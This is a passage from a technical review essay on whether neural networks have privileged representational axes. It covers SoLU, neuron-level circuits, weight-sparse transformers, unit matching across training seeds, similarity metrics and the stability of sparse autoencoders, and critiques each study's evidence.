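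The model is artificial because it only has to reproduce its input, so the hidden ReLU only gets in the way. If the hidden layer had biases, the model would use them to keep its neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained models to compute absolute values, which requires a ReLU, since $|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$. With three features and six neurons, the model learned the obvious solution of giving each feature one neuron for positive values and another for negative ones.

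Language models seem to contain a similar mixture. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained simple classifiers to predict properties of a text from only $k$ neurons. If $k=1$ is enough, a single neuron represents the property. Early layers represented many features through small combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to particular features.

### Designing for alignment

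If superposition is what spoils alignment, an activation function that discourages it should produce cleaner neurons. Elhage and colleagues tried this in *Softmax Linear Units*. They replaced the usual function in a transformer's MLP blocks with SoLU, which a LessWrong summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, gives as

$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x).$$

Softmax gives each neuron a share of a fixed total, with larger values getting much larger shares. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its share. For (4, 0, 0, 0), the shares are about 0.95 for the first neuron and 0.02 for each of the others, so SoLU returns about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length, but each neuron's share is 0.25, so SoLU returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Here, a feature on a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters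 of its strength.

With SoLU, a significantly larger fraction of neurons seemed, on a quick look, to match a readily understandable concept, phrase or category in randomized and blinded tests, and the models performed about as well as before. But the paper also found evidence that SoLU may make some features clearer by "hiding" others, which become even harder to interpret. The formula makes this plausible because it weakens the spread-out feature in the example without removing it, so later layers could still amplify and use it.

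Counting interpretable neurons can't detect this problem, because the count can rise even if the remaining features have become harder to find. Researchers have to intervene on the neurons to find out how much of a model's behaviour they account for.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 460,000 MLP neurons. They looked for *circuits*, small sets of units that are enough to produce the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers had generally considered neurons a poor basis for finding circuits and used SAE features instead. Arora and colleagues argued that the usual comparison was biased against neurons, for two reasons.

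One was the choice of site. Earlier comparisons had used MLP *outputs*, the vectors that a block adds to the residual stream after its second matrix. Arora and colleagues used MLP *activations*, the values of the hidden neurons before that matrix.

The task was to choose the right verb form. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The measure $m$ was the difference between the logits of the two forms. To test a circuit $C$, they froze every unit outside it at its average value and calculated

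$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit frozen. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full preference on its own. They also froze the circuit and left everything else running. If the circuit contains everything that matters for the task, this should remove the preference.

Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs that performed equally well. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because an elementwise function acts on the activations but not on the outputs. The result fits that explanation, but the activations and outputs also differ in other ways. The activations have 14,336 coordinates per layer and the outputs only 4,096. The most important output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers,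 whereas the most important neurons were spread more evenly through the model. Tracing circuits along rotated axes of the same activations would be a cleaner test.

The other reason was how researchers chose units. They can't test every possible circuit, so they estimate how much each unit contributes and keep the highest-scoring ones. A common method, Integrated Gradients, gradually changes a unit's activation from its value on one input to its value on another and averages the gradient along the way. With this method, SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits.

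Arora and colleagues then ranked the units with a method called RelP. RelP holds the parts of the model that make gradients unreliable, such as attention weights and normalization factors, at their values on the current input. It does this only to rank the units, and the final test runs on the original model. About 200 neurons chosen with RelP gave nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text. This closed the gap with SAEs. RelP slightly helped SAEs trained on MLP outputs but didn't help those trained on the residual stream.

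So at least part of the apparent advantage of SAE features came from a ranking method that did worse on neurons. Neurons also have a practical advantage, because SAEs reproduce activations imperfectly and their circuits in this comparison could include the leftover error as an extra unit with no interpretation. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results, with neuron circuits again far smaller than circuits from MLP outputs and competitive with those from SAEs. These results all concern verb agreement, and other tasks might favour a different basis.

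A small circuit may also be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues examined what some neurons in a verb-agreement circuit responded to. One neuron in layer 17 was easy to interpret because it responded to plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 30, had positive activations at the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negative activations on plural forms in other languages. Both relate to grammatical number, but together they don't form a single concept that a person would naturally name. Llama uses gated MLPs, in which neither sign of a neuron's activation is special, so it makes sense to describe the positive and negative activations separately.

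They also asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons with high scores. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

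These interventions are stronger evidence than a list of strongly activating texts, because the neurons had the effects their descriptions suggested. But the 23 neurons are a hand-picked 9 percent of the circuit, and according to the paper, a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For this model, the neuron axes seem to be good places to intervene, and some have clear meanings.

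### Paying for alignment

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, went further than SoLU by restricting the connections between units. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates uses up more of the limited nonzero weights.

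This restriction makes the native axes special even in the residual stream. A neuron that reads one coordinate needs a single nonzero weight. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees in the plane of that coordinate and another, the same neuron needs two weights of about 0.71. After a random rotation of the whole stream, it needs a weight for every coordinate. Rotating the stream and the matrices can leave their combined effect unchanged, but it destroys the sparsity. Gao and colleagues also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each site, which depends on the axes too.

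The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks. The circuit for each task was the smallest one found that could perform it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activations. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error on the training data.

One of the tasks was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model used two MLP neurons in its first layer. One responded to any quotation mark, and the other was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The whole circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

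Another circuit that Gao and colleagues studied tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. From this, they predicted that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended this from neurons to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

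Features still didn't fully align with individual nodes. Some nodes in the quotation-mark circuit had one meaning on all the training data, but others didn't, and for harder tasks the model often spread a concept over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition might always be useful, or that their models were too narrow to give every concept its own node.

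Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of weights held fixed, forcing more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. This is roughly what we would expect from the toy models, since a network that can't share neurons between features must either represent fewer features or be less efficient.

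They also connected a sparse model to an ordinary one by training linear maps between their activations. In the sparse model, one residual coordinate tracked whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. When they changed that coordinate to indicate a single mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. The ordinary model could evidently use the same distinction, but the procedure did not require the distinction to lie along one of that model's own axes.

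## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same axes?

Researchers can look for privileged axes without supplying any concepts by training two networks separately and checking whether their units respond alike to the same inputs. An axis that recurs may not mean anything to people, since a unit could respond to the same jumble of inputs in every network. Conversely, one network could represent sentiment with a single unit while another spreads it over hundreds.

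### Matching units between networks

The numbering of units is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect unit 5 in one network to resemble unit 5 in another. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) ran two networks on the same images and correlated every unit of one with every unit of the other. They then paired the units in two ways. *Semi-matching* pairs each unit in the first network with its most correlated unit in the second, so several units can share a partner. *One-to-one matching* uses every unit only once. For many units, both methods gave the same pairs. Where they differed, one-to-one matching often gave much worse pairs, because a unit whose best match was already taken could be paired with an almost unrelated one.

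Semi-matching can make a wide network look similar to networks that have nothing in common with each other. Khosla and Williams (2023) give an example with three networks in *Soft Matching Distance*. X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z has six units, one copy of each unit in X and Y. X and Y each get a perfect semi-matching score with Z, but they score zero with each other.

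Their alternative, *soft matching*, lets a unit divide its match among several partners. If the networks have $N_x$ and $N_y$ units, each unit in the first has $1/N_x$ to give away and each unit in the second must receive $1/N_y$. The score is

$$\max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i, y_j),$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ gives to unit $j$. In the example, each unit in X has 1/3 to give, but its copy in Z can take only 1/6. The rest goes to units with which it has no correlation, so X and Z score 0.5. For networks of equal size, soft matching gives the same result as one-to-one matching.

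Two layers that carry similar information will have correlated units on almost any axes, so a high score doesn't show that the axes are special. Khosla and Williams controlled for this by rotating one network's axes gradually from the native ones to random ones and recomputing the score at each step.

### Image classifiers and sensory cortex

The score fell steadily as the axes were turned, in both early and late layers. This held for image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, for two different architectures, and for networks trained on different datasets.

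Brown and colleagues got a less encouraging result with similar networks. They trained pairs of ResNet-20 classifiers from different starting weights, at widths up to 32 times the original, and applied one-to-one matching to each pair. Two infinitely wide networks would match perfectly, because the randomness of their starting weights would average out. At the widths they tried, the match was far from perfect and barely changed as width increased. At all but the narrowest width, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

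The findings are compatible because they use different baselines, and native axes can match better than rotated ones while still matching poorly. The untrained baseline is hard to interpret. If the units of an untrained network all respond to something simple like overall contrast, almost any pairing will score well. Scoring the untrained pairs after a rotation would help interpret this baseline.

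Brown and colleagues also tested whether any basis would work. They took a classifier with 92 percent accuracy, randomly rotated the inputs to its first layer of ReLUs, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They repeated this with the second layer, and so on. The error rose about as much as if they had left the frozen layers at random weights. A random basis therefore works badly, but many different bases seem to work equally well, since each training run produces a different one.

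Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report practical advantages of these axes, such as fewer active neurons and less wiring to downstream areas. De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes come much closer to the best possible rotation in vision and hearing than in language models.

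### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues ran the rotation control on the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, including three versions of Mamba, which isn't a transformer. For each unit of a target, they used one set of sentences to find the model's most correlated axis and another set to measure the correlation. They left out the first token and any final punctuation mark, because activations there were often orders of magnitude larger and inflated the results.

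The average correlation between Pythia-160M and each of the other models was 0.27 on native axes and 0.25 on random ones. A second Pythia-160M, trained from a different random seed, had a higher correlation with the first, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about the same amount. So the advantage of native axes doesn't depend on the two models having the same architecture.

The two other kinds of target were brain activity, from scans of people reading 627 sentences, and linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant people find a word.

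| Target | Native minus random correlation | Cases with a native advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Endings of made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammaticality | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
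| Ratings of sensory qualities | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of emotional qualities | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The differences are small but consistent. However, the 12 model-to-model comparisons all involve Pythia-160M, so they are not independent. The brain correlations are only about 0.07 even on the native axes, partly because the scans are noisy. When the same person reread the same sentences, responses at the selected brain locations had an average correlation of only about 0.1 with the earlier responses.

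Semi-matching makes the model-to-model result harder to interpret. Suppose one stream coordinate tracks sentence length closely, and hundreds of units in another model are weakly related to sentence length. All of them can match that coordinate. A random rotation spreads sentence length over every axis, so the score falls even though only one axis was special. Earlier work on outlier dimensions makes this plausible. Repeating the analysis with soft matching, or counting how many different axes are matched, would show whether the advantage extends to many axes.

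The trained rotations that de Varda and colleagues used as an upper bound did better than the native axes for every model and target. With all the language-responsive locations in the brain as the target, correlations in the first experiment were 0.037 on random axes, 0.044 on native axes and 0.057 on trained axes. In the second, they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both experiments, the native correlation was about a third of the way from the random one to the trained one. For the other targets, it was much further from the trained one.

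For linguistic properties, the best rotation is a very demanding comparison. A rotation can place an axis along any direction, so finding the best one for a single property amounts to training a linear classifier and turning an axis to match it. It isn't surprising that a combination of hundreds of units predicts grammaticality better than any one unit. One rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks did as well as separate ones, which is also not very surprising because the tasks involve 23 labels and ratings in total and even the smallest models have 768 stream dimensions.

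In another test, they trained linear readouts to predict each property from all the units at once. In every model, the readout weights had higher kurtosis on native axes than on random ones, meaning that more of the weight was concentrated on a few units. This result describes how units encode content within each model and doesn't show whether other models use corresponding units.

The native advantage seems to come mostly from training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The average advantage rose from 0.003 before training, which they couldn't distinguish from zero, to 0.014 at the end. It grew most after about step 30,000 of 143,000. In the larger models, the overall match had peaked by step 2,000 and then dropped, so the growing advantage wasn't simply due to the models becoming more alike.

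They suggest that the stream may inherit its axes from MLP neurons. If a stream coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, and similar neurons appear in other models, the coordinate will have counterparts there too. Adam's dependence on the axes could encourage this, but they haven't tested the idea.

### Do seeds differ by a random rotation?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to contradict their conclusion. McCann compared nine seeds of Pythia-70m, one of the sizes in the training analysis above, and concluded that the seeds' residual-stream bases differ by a uniformly random rotation.

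There is strong evidence that networks trained from different seeds have similar geometry. In most layers, a sparse autoencoder trained on one seed's activations reconstructed other seeds' activations worse than a constant guess would. McCann then found the rotation $R$ that best maps one seed's activations onto another's. After this rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance. This similarity is compatible with everything de Varda and colleagues found.

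The evidence that $R$ is *random* is weaker. McCann measured its distance from the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every axis in place:

$$\lVert R-I\rVert=\sqrt{2(d-\mathrm{tr}\,R)},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,R$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so the distance is about $\sqrt{2d}$, or 32 for Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions. McCann's average was 31.99.

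But a random reordering of the axes is about as far from the identity as a random rotation is. For a reordering, the trace is the number of units that keep their place, which averages one however many units there are. With 512 units, this gives a distance of about 31.97. By this measure, two networks with the same units in a different order would look randomly rotated.

McCann's second test used the eigenvalues of $R$, which are complex numbers on a circle. For a random rotation, they are spread almost evenly around the circle. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for differences between distributions, detected no difference between the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations and those of random ones (p-value of about 1).

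This test can't distinguish a random reordering of units from a random rotation either. Any reordering is made up of cycles, such as unit 1 moving to place 2, unit 2 to place 3 and unit 3 to place 1. A cycle of length $k$ has $k$ eigenvalues evenly spaced around the unit circle. A random reordering of 512 units has about seven cycles, so the share of its eigenvalues in any arc differs from an even spread by at most about 7/512, or 0.014. With McCann's sample sizes, the test rejects a single matrix at the 5 percent level only if the difference is at least about 0.06.

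Both tests are flawed because they compare $R$ with the identity, which makes their results depend on how each network's units happen to be numbered. Renumbering the units of one network changes the trace and the eigenvalues without changing which units resemble each other.

McCann's distance from $R$ to the *nearest* reordering doesn't have this problem. It would be zero for networks with the same units in a different order, but it was 29.6, which rules out anything close to a one-to-one match. McCann attributes the reduction from 32 to 29.6 entirely to the search for the best reordering, but doesn't give a figure for random rotations. A rough calculation suggests that random rotations should be at least 29.8 from the nearest reordering, or 29.6 if the search can also flip signs, so the fitted rotations may be slightly closer to a reordering than expected by chance. Running the search on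 random rotations would be an easy way to check.

An advantage as small as 0.014 would not be visible in the distance from the identity or in the eigenvalues. It might show up in the distance to the nearest reordering, but only when compared with an accurate baseline. So both studies can be right about their data. Most of the relationship between two seeds looks like an arbitrary rotation, which could easily obscure a weak tendency for native axes to match.

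McCann reports an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 between entries in autoencoder dictionaries trained on different seeds, which is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. If the activations differed by a random rotation, the dictionary directions should too, and the best match among thousands of random directions in 512 dimensions would usually be below 0.2. McCann takes the high similarity as proof that this popular measure is misleading, but that doesn't explain why the similarity is so high. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many entries barely changed during training.

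### When a task forces the axes

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved that under certain conditions two networks must have the same axes. They call two layers *weakly aligned* if a linear map plus a constant turns one layer's activations into the other's without losing information. The layers are *strongly aligned* if their individual axes match, up to order and scale. Their first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the axes that the task uses in the earlier layer must be strongly aligned.

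In a ReLU network, the next layer's activity has a crease wherever a unit's input crosses zero, because the unit's output switches from flat to rising there. A linear map can stretch and tilt this activity, but it can't add or remove a crease. If two networks are weakly aligned at the next layer, they must therefore have creases at the same inputs, so each unit that makes a crease in one network must have a counterpart in the other whose input crosses zero in the same place. Two linear functions that are zero in the same place are multiples of each other, so the two units share an axis.

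An axis counts as used only if some inputs fall on each side of its crease and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. The difficulty of the task enters through $m$, the smallest number of used axes with which a network of the given design can reach a given loss. In a layer with $d$ units, the theorem guarantees that at least $m/d$ of the axes match. In a layer with 1,000 units, at least 60 percent must match if the task requires at least 600 used axes, but the guarantee falls to 5 percent if it requires only 50.

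This could explain why the match that Brown and colleagues measured didn't improve with width. A network 32 times wider probably doesn't need 32 times as many units to classify the same small images. Yamins and Nayebi expect $m/d$ to be moderate or high in many real networks, because models keep improving as they get larger, but they say researchers still have to measure this ratio.

A second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the final layer and works backwards, layer by layer. It requires *minimal* networks, in which no unit duplicates what others in its layer already do, and it excludes certain exceptional weight settings. Randomly chosen weights have zero probability of being exceptional, but training doesn't choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it tends to produce exceptional ones.

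Real networks are only approximately aligned, and the error can grow with each step back through the layers. If it doubled each time, the squared error would grow about a million-fold over ten layers, and the guarantee would be useless unless the final layers matched extremely well. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the growth factors for real architectures.

The theorem about axes doesn't apply to a transformer's residual stream, because no function acts on its coordinates individually, so no crease belongs to a particular coordinate. Weak alignment can still carry over from layer to layer along the stream, but the matching axes appear inside the MLP blocks. Attention heads can also match, up to their internal symmetries. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues, who examined the residual stream in vision transformers, didn't find privileged axes.

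The theory allows shared axes in the residual stream but gives no reason to expect them, so the small effect in language models needs another explanation. Running the rotation control on the MLP neurons of separately trained language models would test the theory much more directly.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the axes matter for performance. They trained 180 small image classifiers, pushing one layer of each towards or away from the corresponding layer of a reference network, as measured by soft matching. For every layer tested, the networks pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately than those pushed away, and the gap was larger for deeper layers.

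Soft matching depends on a layer's geometry as well as its axes. Pushing a network away from a good reference may therefore damage its geometry, and pushing it towards one gives it information about a good solution. A cleaner experiment would keep the distances between activation vectors fixed and vary only the axes. The retraining experiment by Brown and colleagues comes closer, because a rotation preserves distances until the ReLU is applied, but it compared a network's own axes with random ones, not with another network's.

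### What could two networks have in common?

If the same axes appear in two training runs, they are not an accident of either run, but they might come from anything the runs share. For example, Brown and colleagues trained a second network on top of another's frozen early layers, and sharing just two blocks made the later units match much better. Two models fine-tuned from the same original may likewise have matching axes only because they inherited them.

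The language models in de Varda and colleagues' study differ in architecture, but developers usually train such models with some version of Adam on large and probably overlapping collections of text. Comparing models trained with Adam to models trained with an optimizer that ignores the axes would help separate the optimizer's effect from other causes. If the native advantage in the residual stream disappeared, that advantage would reflect the optimizer rather than language. If MLP neurons still matched, that would support the idea that the task determines their axes.

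The brain is the only target in the study that shares neither an optimizer nor an architecture with the models, so it provides the best evidence against a purely technical cause. But each location in a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons, so a match doesn't mean that a model's unit corresponds to a neuron. A match also doesn't require a shared concept, since something as simple as sentence length might affect both a brain region and a stream coordinate.

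## How much do the analyst's tools decide?

A search for privileged directions can just return the directions its method started from. For example, neuron viewers, the programs people use to browse a model's units, typically give each unit its own page and list the inputs that activate it most. Automatic description tools then use a language model to write a short label based on those inputs. These tools would produce just as many pages and labels if someone had rotated the activations first.

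### One neuron, two patterns

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the sentences that most activate a neuron can be misleading. They ran a large dataset of sentences through BERT, an early transformer language model, and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in the final layer. Those sentences shared a clear pattern, but the same neuron's top sentences from another dataset shared a different one.

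"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow slice of possible English that each text dataset covers. To see how a narrow dataset can cause it, suppose a unit's activation is 0.6 times the strength of a "dates" feature plus 0.8 times the strength of an "insults" feature. An encyclopedia has many dates and almost no insults, so the sentences that activate the unit most all contain dates. In film dialogue, they all contain insults. An analyst who used only one of these datasets could label the unit "dates" or "insults" and miss that it responds to both.

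Looking only at the top of the list makes this worse, because the top 20 sentences out of a million are 0.002 percent of the data and show little about what the unit does on the rest.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend running such experiments on several datasets. This tests the unit's label, but not whether the unit deserved separate study. A random direction could have a label that holds up on every dataset, so testing the choice of axes still requires a rotation control.

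### Metrics that ignore the axes

Some methods for comparing networks would miss privileged axes even if there were any. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 30 measures of how similar two networks' activations are, along with the transformations that leave each measure unchanged.

Two popular ones ignore rotations entirely. Orthogonal Procrustes distance finds the rotation or reflection that brings one network's activations closest to the other's, then measures the remaining gap. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the dot products between activation vectors in one network with those in the other. If $X$ and $Y$ are tables of activations with one row per input and columns that average zero, its linear version is

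$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Unit matching does depend on the axes. Suppose a two-unit network produces the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) on four inputs. We can compare it with three altered copies.

| Altered copy | CKA | Average correlation of matched units |
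|---|---|---|
| Units in the opposite order | 1 | 1 |
| Activations rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 0.71 |
| Second unit multiplied by 10 | 0.71 | 1 |

CKA scores the rotated copy as identical to the original, but not the rescaled copy. Unit matching gives the opposite result. The two methods measure different things, so neither result is wrong.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, is harder to classify. It computes the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network and compares the two resulting tables. If similarity is measured by Euclidean distance, rotations don't change the result. But it is usually measured by the correlation between two activation vectors, which is computed after subtracting the mean of each vector's coordinates. Then, as with LayerNorm, only rotations that preserve the all-ones direction are guaranteed to leave the result unchanged.

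Klabunde and colleagues advise choosing a measure that ignores exactly the differences one considers irrelevant. If the four vectors above were inputs to a ReLU layer, the neighbouring weights could compensate for the tenfold rescaling but not the rotation, so CKA would be a poor guide to whether two such layers can do the same job. The survey includes a variant of Procrustes distance that Godfrey and colleagues designed for this case. But in an RMSNorm residual stream, rotations don't change the network's function, so CKA is a sensible choice.

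A similarity measure that ignores too many differences can be useless. Canonical correlation analysis, for example, gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation of either representation. When there are more units than inputs, it treats all full-rank representations as equivalent, so comparing two 4,096-unit layers on 1,000 images would generally give a perfect score whatever the networks had learned.

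### Dictionaries that depend on training choices

The directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend on its own training, although they may look more like discoveries because the SAE doesn't start from the native axes. For example, suppose a layer's state is always (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), and the SAE's activations can't be negative.

If the SAE can use only one dictionary entry at a time, it needs three entries, one along each vector. With two at a time, it can rebuild all three vectors with zero error from entries along the two axes, or from entries at −10 and 100 degrees. Which pair it learns therefore depends on its random starting weights.

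An L1 penalty on the sum of the SAE's activations breaks this tie in favor of entries along the axes. With those entries, the three vectors need total activations of 1, 1 and 2, compared with about 1.23, 1.23 and 2.47 with the wider pair. In a larger dictionary, the penalty also favors a third entry along (1, 1), which reduces the total for that vector from 2 to 1.41. The learned directions therefore change with the seed, the penalty and the size of the dictionary, even though the data stay the same.

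Real SAEs vary in similar ways. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 entries on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, even at the same level of sparsity. The example would suggest this, although it is far too simple to explain the result. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that features also vary with dictionary size, and concluded that features aren't canonical units of analysis.

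Gerasimov and colleagues themselves trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none, with relatively few in between. This average doesn't necessarily contradict the 30 percent figure, because the models, layers and dictionary sizes all differed. The threshold is also fairly generous, since two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart.

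The features that recurred also mattered more. Removing them made the SAE's reconstruction much worse and damaged GPT-2's predictions when that reconstruction was put back into the model. Removing four times as many unstable features had much less effect. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88 percent accuracy from automatically generated descriptions alone.

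Even the unstable features must lie in similar regions of the space across runs, because a classifier that learned to recognise them by their directions in one run worked about as well on other runs. Gerasimov et al. conclude that different runs often produce different axes for the same subspace. They also report that these subspaces overlap across runs, but that is weaker evidence because the unstable features had an effective rank of about 60 percent of the stream's dimensions, and any two subspaces that large will overlap considerably.

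Researchers can also make SAEs more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly tuned the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The dictionary is stable partly because they selected recurring features, but it shows that greater stability need not mean much lower accuracy.

A harder problem for SAEs is that they can yield features with plausible automatic descriptions even when trained on transformers with random weights, a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that Gerasimov and colleagues cite. A random network still tends to give similar inputs similar activation vectors, so its activations keep much of the structure of the text. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that the trained network learned a feature. Finding the same feature across SAE seeds doesn't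 settle this either, because the text has the same structure in every run. The effect on GPT-2's predictions is better evidence, since it at least shows that the trained model depends on those directions.

### Choosing an anchor

An analyst can also build the basis around a chosen direction. Starting from the direction of the predicted token, Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, splits each residual vector into four parts:

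- P is the part along the predicted token's direction.
- D is the part along the leading principal axes, across prompts, of what remains after removing P.
- S is the part along the leading principal axes after removing D as well.
- F is everything else, which covers thousands of dimensions.

D, S and F are all exactly perpendicular to the prediction direction. Guda describes D as close to the prediction and F as far from it, where "close" means only that a part comes early in an ordering by variance. Both the right angles and the ordering follow from the construction, as Guda says.

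Everything else was measured, in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. But a measured result may be one that almost any anchor would give. For instance, Guda found average angles of about 84 to 87 degrees between the prediction direction and the main axes of variance, which is no closer to perpendicular than a random direction would be. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically makes an angle of about 89 degrees with any given axis and about 87 degrees with a 12-dimensional subspace. These angles therefore don't support Guda's suggestion that models turn their variance away from the output.

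In F, prompts from the same group (such as variants of one question) were *less* similar to each other than to prompts from other groups in 27 of 30 combinations of model and prompt set. Guda calls this surprising and lists it among the findings that don't follow from the construction.

It may, however, be largely a matter of arithmetic. D and S contain the largest differences between prompts, which probably include most of the differences between group averages. Suppose they contain all of them. Within each group, the deviations that remain in F then add up to zero. In a group of $n$ prompts, the average dot product between two of these deviations is

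$$-\frac{1}{n-1}$$

times their average squared length, or minus one third for a group of four. Between groups, the average is zero. The prompts in a group would therefore look unusually dissimilar in F even if the network did nothing to separate them. If this is the explanation, the reversal should also appear with a random anchor.

The interventions are more informative. At every step of text generation, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within one part, about 70 percent of the way through the network. Rotating D first changed the output after 1.17 tokens on average, and often led to a different kind of response, such as writing advice instead of a story. Rotating S first changed the output after 5.63 tokens on average, and the response usually kept the same framing. Rotating a random 12-dimensional subspace first changed the output after 22.86 tokens on average.

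These effects on the models' behaviour are real, but they may have nothing to do with the anchor. D has the most variance by construction, so rotating it will usually move the activation vector further than rotating S or a random subspace. Comparing rotations that move the vector by equal amounts would help test whether the anchor matters.

Guda also measured how tightly the activation vectors cluster in D, S and F. The contrast between the parts was stronger than in a comparison that ordered directions by variance alone, which recovered only 46 percent of the contrast on the most varied prompts. But that comparison also divided the space differently, and Guda wrote on LessWrong that it "is not a true control". The paper says nobody has yet run the obvious test, which is to repeat the analysis with another token's direction or a random one. Until someone runs it, the case for the prediction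 direction as a privileged anchor is weak, even though some of the subspaces Guda found clearly matter.

### Can we read single coordinates?

The boldest recent claim for the native axes is that one can read the residual stream coordinate by coordinate, using only whether each number is positive or negative. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, ran every token in the vocabulary through a model on its own and recorded the signs of its residual coordinates. For each of 175 concepts, they picked 50 example tokens. They scored each coordinate by how well its sign separated the examples from the rest of the vocabulary:

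$$\text{score}=\frac{1+|p^+-p^-|}{2},$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the shares of examples and of other tokens for which the coordinate is positive.

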